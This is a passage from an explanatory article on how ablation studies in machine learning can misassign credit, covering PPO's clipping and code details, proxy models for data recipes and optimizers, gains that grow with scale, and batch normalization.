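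The evidence for the stop hook is much better on a second simulator, OpenFOAM, which models fluid flow. The four combinations with the hook scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697. The hook's main effect is +0.168, and no other aid's is larger than 0.007. Each combination had only one run, but a gap this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

On a third simulator, LAMMPS, which models molecules, they credit memory with the largest effect for one of the two language models they tried, a gain of 2.13 points on a ten-point scale. They tested six combinations there. One had no aids, and the other five had memory plus at least one other aid. Because they never tested memory alone, the 2.13 points are the average gain from memory and other aids together.

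### Two algorithms and a set of code details

The best-known case of misplaced credit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. Training alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and using the batch to improve the policy. If the policy changes too much in one round, the batch no longer reflects what the new policy would do, and performance can collapse.

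Trust Region Policy Optimization, or TRPO, dates from 2015 and puts an explicit limit on how far the policy's action probabilities may move in each round. Two years later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which is simpler. PPO looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

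min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* )

Here *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average action, and "clip" keeps ρ within the range. If ε is 0.2 and a good action started with a probability of 10%, raising its probability past 12% brings no further benefit. Schulman and colleagues reported that PPO outperformed other methods of its kind on simulated robots and Atari games, and many researchers credited the clipping.

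*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine further techniques in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. The code rescaled rewards, normalised the program's observations, set the initial weights in a particular way and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. It also clipped the value function, the network's forecast of future reward. The TRPO code that people compared with PPO lacked these techniques.

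They first ran a full factorial on four of the nine techniques, with five seeds for each of the 16 combinations on two simulated robots. They tuned the learning rate separately for every combination, which Zhao and colleagues did not do. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a large difference, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three. Including the other five techniques would have raised the number of combinations to 512, more than they could run.

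Next they treated the techniques as one bundle and ran each algorithm with and without it. PPO-M is PPO without the bundle, and TRPO+ is TRPO with a similar bundle. Each average comes from at least 80 training runs. The last four rows below are calculated from their results, using the formulas from the invented cases.

| | Walker2d (two legs) | Hopper (one leg) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
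| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Total gain, TRPO to PPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Interaction | +298 | −52 | −312 |
| Shapley credit of the PPO algorithm | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Shapley credit of the code details | 408 | 397 | 288 |

The published version of PPO scored 501 points higher than the published version of TRPO on Walker2d. Measured by Shapley value, the code details account for about four-fifths of the gain on Walker2d and Hopper, though someone who compared only the published versions would credit the better algorithm. On Humanoid, the details account for more than the whole gain, because TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 points.

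The combined effect of the algorithm and the details was larger than the sum of their separate effects on Walker2d and smaller on Humanoid, with no clear interaction on Hopper. These conclusions allow for margins of error of about 220 points for Walker2d and Hopper and 60 for Humanoid, calculated by combining the published 95% confidence intervals. An ablation on only one robot would have been misleading about the other two.

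Engstrom and colleagues summarise the same data differently. For the algorithm and the details separately, they take the larger of the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects, ignoring sign. This gives 242 points for the algorithm and 557 for the details on Walker2d, and 224 and 444 on Humanoid. This is a fair way to show which choice changes the score more. But PPO scored 224 points lower than TRPO+ on Humanoid, and a reader could easily mistake that figure for an improvement.

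Their comparison has its own confounder. PPO used the details in the standard code, while the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO+ and added a schedule for its limit on policy changes. They also tuned other settings separately for each algorithm. Some of TRPO+'s lead on Humanoid may come from this extra search. The comparison of TRPO with TRPO+ still shows that the details can matter a great deal, but the "details" in the table are not exactly the same for PPO and TRPO+.

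### PPO without its clipping

Replacing PPO with TRPO changes more than the clipping, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. They again searched for the best combination of code details.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO-M (clipping, no code details) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

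"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" concludes that clipping is not necessary for high performance, and that PPO without clipping often matches standard PPO. It did on Humanoid. On Hopper, the unclipped version was 142 points behind, slightly more than the margin of error of about 130. On Walker2d it was 425 points behind and the confidence intervals did not overlap, even though it had the benefit of an extra search for good implementation details.

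Some later accounts leave out the exception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably from the full algorithm", but the Walker2d result contradicts this.

In the search, the best learning rate for the policy was five to eight times lower without clipping than with it, on all three robots. A low learning rate also keeps the policy from changing too fast, so it may have partly replaced the clipping, like the second filter in the overlapping case. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who retunes can often do without clipping, but not what would happen if someone deleted the clipping from a working program and changed nothing else.

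### What later experiments added

Later in 2020, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google ran a far larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They warned that changing one choice while holding related ones fixed can mislead, and gave the learning rate and the batch size as an example.

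The researchers could not test every combination of settings, and picking every setting at random produced agents that barely learned. So they grouped the choices they expected to interact, which gave eight groups, then randomized one group at a time and kept everything else at good default values. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores rather than the mean. The 95th percentile is roughly the best score a developer could expect from that option after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group. A main effect, by contrast, also averages over bad settings that nobody would use.

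PPO's clipped objective beat the other objectives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. Two objectives that put no limit on how far the policy moves did worse on every robot. The comparison did not include TRPO, so it doesn't overturn Engstrom and colleagues' finding about PPO and TRPO. But it shows that the choice of objective can matter a lot when all the objectives share the same code details.

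The code details had mixed effects. Normalising the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Giving the policy's last layer smaller initial weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Engstrom and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate during training was necessary for the best results, but here it made little difference except on one robot that they had not used. Clipping the value function hurt performance at every setting, so a developer who copied the whole bundle because it helps would also copy a harmful component.

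Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) studied ratio clipping directly in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*. At the start of each round the new policy matches the old one, so every ratio is 1 and the first update is identical with or without clipping. Any effect must come from later updates on the same batch, so clipping interacts with the number of passes over the data.

Sun and colleagues found that clipping restrained the ratios only loosely. With ε at 0.1, their best setting for a four-legged robot, the ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. The range grew with more passes. The researchers then removed the clipping and ended each round as soon as the ratios moved too far on average. This version outperformed PPO on many tasks.

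Together, these studies suggest that PPO needs some limit on how far the policy moves, and that clipping is one of several ways to provide it. If so, removing clipping while another limit is in place will make clipping look less important than it is. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that explicit penalties for changing the policy rarely helped, and they suspect that PPO's objective had already made the penalties redundant.

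All of this evidence comes from a small set of simulated tasks. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt tested PPO outside the usual benchmarks and found three situations in which the standard version fails and alternatives succeed. They argue that many design choices in reinforcement learning are tied to the environments used to test them.

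### Details that nobody listed

Even a full factorial covers only the components that the experimenters vary, and the results may depend on the rest of the program, which stays fixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the value function's targets hurt performance on Walker2d, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had found that a form of it helped there. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because they had switched off value clipping for the experiment. If they are right, whether rescaling helps or hurts depends on a setting that the experiment did not vary.

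A comparison between two programs has a worse problem, because any unlisted difference between them is a confounder. That is how PPO's clipping got credit for gains that came from reward scaling and weight initialization. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the details needed to reproduce PPO's published results. If each could be on or off, testing every combination would take about 137 billion runs.

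The problem extends to language models, which developers often train with PPO to produce answers that people prefer. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) identified important details in OpenAI's original code for this kind of training that others often overlook. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the main lesson of the PPO studies as "the implementation is part of the algorithm."

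Implementing both methods in one codebase, as Narang and colleagues did with Transformer modifications, removes the unlisted differences between the methods. But the details they then share may suit one better than the other.

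## Do ablations on small models predict what works in large ones?

Most ablations also use a single model size, usually far smaller than the one the developers care about. A company planning a very large language model generally has to infer from small models what a data filter or a new layer will do at full size, because full-size ablations cost too much.

Researchers estimate the cost of training a language model as

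*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Larger models also need more data. If a developer raises *N* and *D* in proportion, a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much to train. A leave-one-out study of ten components, with a single run for each, costs eleven times as much as the model itself, and a developer who spends most of the budget on one final run can't afford ten more.

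Developers train small models, called proxy models, to predict which choice will be best for a larger one, the target model. To choose between two data filters, a team might train a model with 150 million parameters on the output of each, then use the filter that produced the better model for a target with 1 billion parameters. If the proxies and the target are trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, each proxy takes about 2% as much compute to train as the target.

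Teams seldom find out whether a small-model result holds for the large model, because they normally train only one large model, using the data filter that won the ablation. Even if that model does well, they don't know whether the losing filter would have done better.

### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) also trained the target models for the losing choices. They compared 25 data recipes, including well-known collections of web text, versions of them with one source removed (such as code or Reddit posts) or with stricter quality filters, and mixtures. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each recipe, with three random seeds per size. Below 1 billion parameters, they stopped the second and third seeds after 25% of the compute budget. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, or almost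 twelve years on an eight-chip machine.

They scored the proxies by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes for which the small models pick the same winner as the large ones:

decision accuracy = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1[ sign(*ŷ*ᴀ − *ŷ*ʙ) = sign(*y*ᴀ − *y*ʙ) ]

Here *P* is the set of all pairs of recipes A and B, *ŷ* is the score that the small models predict, and *y* is the mean score of the three large models. The bracket equals 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, so random guessing would get about 150 right.

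The ranking at 150 million parameters, based on the average score on ten multiple-choice tests, got about 80% of the 300 pairs right. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on the proxies. It made little difference whether that compute went into a small model trained to the end or a larger one stopped early.

The 60 wrong pairs are probably less serious than they sound, because decision accuracy counts every mistake equally and small models are most likely to confuse recipes that perform almost the same. Some of the mistakes may also come from random variation in the large models' results. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tests, so training the large models again might change which recipe wins in a few pairs.

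### Tests that small models cannot predict

Decision accuracy varied widely between the ten tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better recipe with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Predictions for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, took far more compute. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the better recipe was hard to predict at every size.

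Predictions were worst on BoolQ, where they were no better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target models themselves. Even the 1-billion-parameter models did little better than guessing there, so there was hardly a real ranking to predict.

Magnusson and colleagues explain much of the variation in how easy tests are to predict by two quantities, the noise in scores between seeds and the spread in scores between recipes. A test is easy to predict if the recipes' scores are far apart compared with the noise. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, has little noise, and ARC Easy has a wide spread.

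The choice of metric can make small models better predictors of large ones. Suppose a better recipe raises the probability that a small model gives to the right answer from 5% to 15%, while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The model has improved, but it still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by the probability of the right answer, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from about chance to 80%, even though they still judged the large models by accuracy. When the small models were close to the target size, plain accuracy became the better predictor.

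The change of metric did not improve decision accuracy on two mathematics tests. Accuracy on these passed 80% only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability. Predicting that probability is less useful to a developer who wants a model that solves the problems.

### One ranking or a fitted curve

A ranking at one size can't anticipate a crossover, where one recipe leads in small models and another leads in large ones. The usual remedy is a scaling law, a curve fitted to models of several sizes and extended to the target. Magnusson and colleagues fitted two curves for each recipe:

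*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*

accuracy(*L*) = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

The first equation predicts the loss *L* from the compute *C*. As compute grows, the loss falls towards a floor *E*. The second equation uses an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from the loss, because accuracy stays near chance in weak models, then climbs and levels off as models improve. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the small models' results.

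The study tested eight versions of this curve-fitting method, and none led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute. Fitting a curve requires training models of at least three sizes, and the same compute could instead train one larger proxy. Errors in the fitted constants also distort the prediction more as the curve extends further beyond the data. However, the eight versions are fairly simple and the study used only one ratio of tokens to parameters, so a better method might still beat the ranking.

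The ranking of two designs can reverse as models get larger. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests how many times to repeat a small dataset during training. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. That is more than ten times the largest gap between any two of the better designs in Zhao and colleagues' loss results. The reversal is probably because larger models memorise repeated text sooner. A developer who copied the small model's setting to the larger one would have repeated the data too often.

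### A learning rate that changes the winner

A small change in learning rate can also reverse an ablation's result, even when model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on either the web dataset DCLM or a version of it from which they had removed repetitive text more strictly. They used three seeds and two similar learning rates, both within the range developers normally choose. The original DCLM gave better validation loss and a better average on five tests at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the higher rate.

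So the learning rate and the data interact, in the same way as the filter and the gated layers in the invented ablation table. Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen by looking at a single step of training. Let *θ* be the model's weights, *η* the learning rate, and *g* the gradient of the training loss, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. One step moves the weights from *θ* to *θ* − *ηg*. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives the change in validation loss:

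Δ*L* ≈ −*η* (*g*ᵥ · *g*) + (*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

In the first term, *g*ᵥ is the gradient of the validation loss. The alignment, *a* = *g*ᵥ · *g*, is large when the training data moves the weights in a direction that also helps on the validation text. In the second term, *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The curvature, *b* = *g*ᵀ*Hg*, measures how sharply that loss curves upward along the step, and a long step overshoots when *b* is large.

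The alignment term grows with *η* and the curvature term with *η*². At a very low learning rate, the recipe with the better alignment wins. At higher rates its lead can disappear if its curvature is also higher, and the two recipes tie at

*η* = 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

In an invented example, a loosely cleaned dataset has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 12, and a strictly cleaned one has an alignment of 0.9 and a curvature of 8. The two tie at a learning rate of 0.05.

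| Learning rate | Change in loss, loose | Change in loss, strict | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0094 | −0.0086 | loose |
| 0.04 | −0.0304 | −0.0296 | loose |
| 0.06 | −0.0384 | −0.0396 | strict |
| Best rate for each recipe | −0.0417 | −0.0506 | strict |

A team that happened to pick 0.04 would choose the loose dataset and a team that picked 0.06 would choose the strict one, even though both could say they had treated the two recipes equally.

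### Training the proxy very slowly

Wang and colleagues argue that a data team should look for the recipe that gives the best model after someone has tuned the training settings for that recipe. At large AI companies, they write, one team usually selects the data and another then tunes the training. Tuning every proxy model would identify the best recipe but would take many runs. To reduce the number of runs, they propose training every proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but the team only needs to know how they rank.

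To test this, they built 23 recipes by changing the mix of sources, the quality filter, the removal of duplicates or the whole dataset. For the large models, they searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Trying every combination takes 72 runs per recipe. The whole project took more than 20,000 runs.

With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and a tuned target of 774 million parameters was below 0.75. (It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.) With rates under 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy. For a target of 1 billion parameters, it exceeded 0.95. The paper gives the rate behind that last figure as 10⁻⁵ in the introduction but 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the matching plot. Both are well below the usual rate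 for that proxy, 3 × 10⁻⁴. The paper recommends a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so the discrepancy matters mainly to anyone repeating the experiment.

The Taylor expansion explains why rankings flip, but it doesn't show that a very low learning rate finds the recipe that is best after tuning. In the invented example, the loose dataset wins at the low rate, but the strict one wins when each gets its own best rate. For a single step, the largest possible fall in loss is *a*²/(2*b*), which depends on curvature as well as alignment.

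Wang and colleagues offer two other reasons to trust the method. Across the 23 recipes, a small model's loss at a very low learning rate correlated strongly with its loss after full tuning. They also prove a theorem about a simpler kind of network, in which the first layer is random and frozen and only the second layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and trains for long enough at a low enough rate, it ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. The experiments are the main evidence, because the proof assumes that the training labels contain no noise, whereas in ordinary text many different words can follow the same sentence.

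Those experiments may slightly overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues point out that at a very low rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. Their main validation text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and 10 of the 23 recipes were variations on the Pile, so a measure of similarity should do well there. It might do worse with a filter like the invented one, which raised exam accuracy but worsened the loss on unfiltered web text. But the low rate also improved the rankings on most of the five ordinary tests, so similarity to the Pile is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

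### Two definitions of the best recipe

Wang and colleagues criticise Magnusson and colleagues for using one fixed set of training settings for every recipe. Magnusson and colleagues did use a formula to adjust the learning rate and batch size to the size of the model, so that badly chosen settings would not distort the comparison between sizes. But at any given size, all 25 recipes got the same settings.

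This affects the 1-billion-parameter results as well as the proxies. If a data recipe needs a lower learning rate than the formula gives, it may lose at both sizes, and the proxy's prediction would count as correct even though the recipe would have won after tuning. The 80% figure therefore measures how well small models predict large ones when neither is tuned to the data. That suits a developer who keeps standard training settings and changes only the data. Wang and colleagues' test is better for a company that retunes its large model for each dataset.

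The two groups report similar results but describe them differently. Magnusson and colleagues call 80% of pairs a strong baseline, while Wang and colleagues call a rank correlation below 0.75 poor. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs agree. The correlation of 0.92 at the very low learning rate corresponds to about 88%. This is only a rough comparison because the studies use different recipes and metrics, but it suggests that the very low learning rate could remove close to half of the wrong decisions.

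### Speed-ups that shrink

Unequal tuning is also a confounder. It usually favours the new method, because its inventors spend weeks finding good settings for it but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for this confounder in research on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models have used an optimizer called AdamW, but many papers claim that a newer one trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Several of those papers had borrowed the learning rate for their AdamW baseline from OpenAI's GPT-3, a far larger model. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for a model with about 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast, so a weak baseline could account for a claimed doubling of speed.

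Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because their best settings differ. Lion, a newer optimizer, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and its competitors separately by the same procedure. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered it by that much. They did this for models of up to about 500 million parameters and several amounts of data.

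To express the results as speed-ups, they fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls with more training tokens and calculated

speed-up = (tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (tokens the new optimizer needs)

After equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. Their advantage shrank from 1.3–1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer brought better test scores. In the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%.

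The shrinking gain may partly come from the tuning. A full search for every optimizer's best settings at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers predicted them from the smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, its measured speed-up at 1.2 billion would be too low. But the gain was already shrinking between the smaller sizes, where they had tuned every optimizer directly.

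The ranking of the optimizers also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best for models trained on about 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. Rankings could also change within a run, because some optimizers lost much of their early advantage when the learning rate came down at the end. A team that stops its proxy runs early to save money could therefore pick the wrong optimizer, although stopping early did little harm when Magnusson and colleagues compared data recipes.

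Batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, may matter too. In a concurrent benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's group used much smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments. The two groups ranked the optimizers differently even though both tuned carefully. Some training settings likewise switched from helping to hurting during one AI agent's search.

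Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 training runs. These predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but they did not train a model of that size. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon, which suggests that they expected a benefit, but Wen and colleagues cite no ablation at that size that would show whether there is one.

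### Gains that grow

Other improvements become more valuable with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied the changes that reduced the compute needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. It measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. The single ablations used a Transformer with just 3.6 million parameters and tried at least three learning rates for each version.

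| Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale signals after each sublayer | Rescale them before it | 1.87× |
| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Mark word positions with fixed waves | Rotate the vectors that attention compares | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

They then compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, far less than the 21.7 times predicted from the separate gains. When they reversed four of the newer choices in the Transformer at once, the effect was again smaller than predicted. Efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the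 separate ablations.

These totals come from curves fitted to many models. Individual training runs give 5.9 times instead of 7.9, and 2.7 times instead of 1.33, so the size of the shortfall depends on the method. With either method, the single ablations overstate the total, as they did for the search tool and its document library.

To see whether the gains depended on size, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. They fitted these curves to the best loss *L* for each amount of compute *C*:

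Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 *C*^−0.093

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 *C*^−0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match the loss of a Transformer that uses compute *C*, the LSTM needs compute in proportion to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as *C*^0.39, so it multiplies by about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. Within the range they measured, the advantage rose from 7.9 times to 29 times.

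Most of the other changes showed no such growth. The Transformer with the four older choices had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), and the choice between SGD and AdamW made little difference to the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a leading model's training budget in 2023. By the 6*ND* formula, their largest Transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷, so they extrapolate by a factor of tens of thousands. At the 2023 budget they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, most of it from the switch to Transformers. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485 times, and if it were 25% larger, 35,860 times, even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. They acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as thoroughly as Transformers, and better settings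 could narrow the gap. The growth within the measured range is good evidence, but the 2023 figure is a rough estimate.

Growth of this kind creates the opposite risk to a shrinking speed-up, because a component with a small effect in a proxy could matter a great deal in the target. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs hurt small models and help large ones. A team that discards everything that fails at small scale would miss those designs. Testing at several sizes helps when the trends differ as much as those of LSTMs and Transformers. The 25 data recipes had more similar trends, which may be why Magnusson and colleagues found no advantage in fitting curves over ranking the recipes at a single size.

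### Above one billion parameters

The "large" models in these experiments are small by current standards. The biggest had about 1 billion parameters in the two studies of data recipes, 1.2 billion in the study of optimizers and 29 million in the comparison with LSTMs. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is a sevenfold increase, but a developer who tests a filter at 1 billion and uses it at 400 billion assumes the result holds across a 400-fold increase, which none of these experiments tested.

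There seems to be little public evidence from larger models. For pretraining, the main training on large amounts of text, Zhao and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters. All nine modifications that finished training at that size had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, seven of them improvements and two clear failures. But the seven improvements ranked differently at the two sizes. The rank correlation was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven methods and one seed each. HybridNorm, which had looked good at 1.2 billion, broke down in training at 3 billion. Small models may therefore be more reliable for separating useful changes from harmful ones than for finding the best of several useful ones.

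Two papers from 2026 reach 7 billion parameters, but both concern the shorter training that follows pretraining. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods that teach a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Rankings at 3 billion parameters or below did not predict the ranking at 7 billion, where SimPO came first. According to the paper, the ranking changed because the larger models could already do the reasoning, so the methods differed mainly in how reliably the models put their answers in the required format. Noise may also have contributed, since the choice of method typically changed the score by about 1 point, while the standard deviation between two runs of the same method with different random seeds was 2 points at 3 billion parameters.

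Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had a better result with data. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to search for good sets of example instructions and answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a range of those sets, good and bad. The rank correlation between the two models' results was 0.82, which means they put roughly four in five pairs of sets in the same order. The researchers made only one such check, and they describe the small model's ranking as an approximate signal of data quality.

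## Does an ablation show why a component works?

Even a gain that appears at every model size can have several explanations. The invented web filter removed both false statements and short pages, so an ablation of the whole filter could not show which removal raised exam accuracy.

### What a fall in the score can mean

Removing a component may lower a model's score because the component did what its designers say, or because it helped in some other way. The score may also fall because developers tuned everything else with the component in place. For example, a developer who removed PPO's clipping without lowering the learning rate would probably measure the effect of a learning rate that is now too high, as well as the loss of the clipping.

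The weights of a finished model can depend on a part in the same way. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's output with another value. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement gives later layers misleading information, either because it is typical of a different input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of what those layers receive.

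Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The researchers disabled one component at a time, first by setting its output to zero and then by setting it to the constant that did the least damage. Neither value carries any information about the sentence, so they attribute the difference in damage to spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads later layers. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, so most of the damage from zeroing it came from the model's reaction to an unfamiliar value. Even the 11.1% may include some spoofing, because any constant can mislead later layers.

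The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the context intact. The resulting ranking of components correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from replacing outputs with the best constant, but at only 0.59 with the ranking from replacing them with zero.

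Retraining the model without the part avoids spoofing, because the remaining parts never come to depend on it. But the retrained model still doesn't show what the missing part did, as researchers found with one of the most widely used components in deep learning.

### Batch normalization and its first explanation

Batch normalization is a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. Training uses a small batch of examples at each step, and the layer looks at the values *x* that a unit produces across the batch. It subtracts their mean *μ* and divides by their standard deviation *σ*:

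*x̂* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

*y* = *γx̂* + *β*

The network learns *γ* and *β*, so it can restore whatever scale suits the next layer. If a unit produces 2, 4 and 6 for three examples, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the earlier layers then change and the unit produces 12, 14 and 16, the normalised values stay the same.

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the layer and argued that it speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Every update to an early layer changes the distribution of the inputs that later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep adjusting.

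"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" offers evidence from a small network trained to read handwritten digits, with and without batch normalization. The normalized network was more accurate, and the inputs to one typical unit drifted much less during training. Both differences came from adding batch normalization, so the experiment can't show that the steadier inputs caused the better accuracy.

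Their larger experiment used Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization, other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

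The paper's abstract reports 14 times fewer training steps, a figure from the third row. For that version, Ioffe and Szegedy also removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large weights and shuffled the data more thoroughly, among other changes. Batch normalization alone cut training steps by a factor of 2.3. When they tried the fivefold learning rate without it, the weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them, so batch normalization and the learning rate interact strongly.

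Ioffe and Szegedy also trained Inception with sigmoid units, which are hard to train. It reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalization and the other changes, while the original Inception with sigmoid units never did better than chance. They wrote that this verified the role of internal covariate shift. But the result would look the same if batch normalization helped in some other way, and their paper describes a few. For instance, doubling a layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights, which keeps them from growing out of control.

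### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by keeping the layer and bringing back the instability. They trained a standard image classifier on small photographs in three versions: without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise. The noisy version worked as follows:

1. The layer normalises each unit's values as usual.
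2. For each unit, the program draws a random shift between −0.5 and 0.5 and a random scale between 1 and 1.25.
3. It varies both slightly from one example to the next.
4. It multiplies each value by its scale, adds the shift and passes the result on.
5. At the next training step, it draws a new shift and a new scale.

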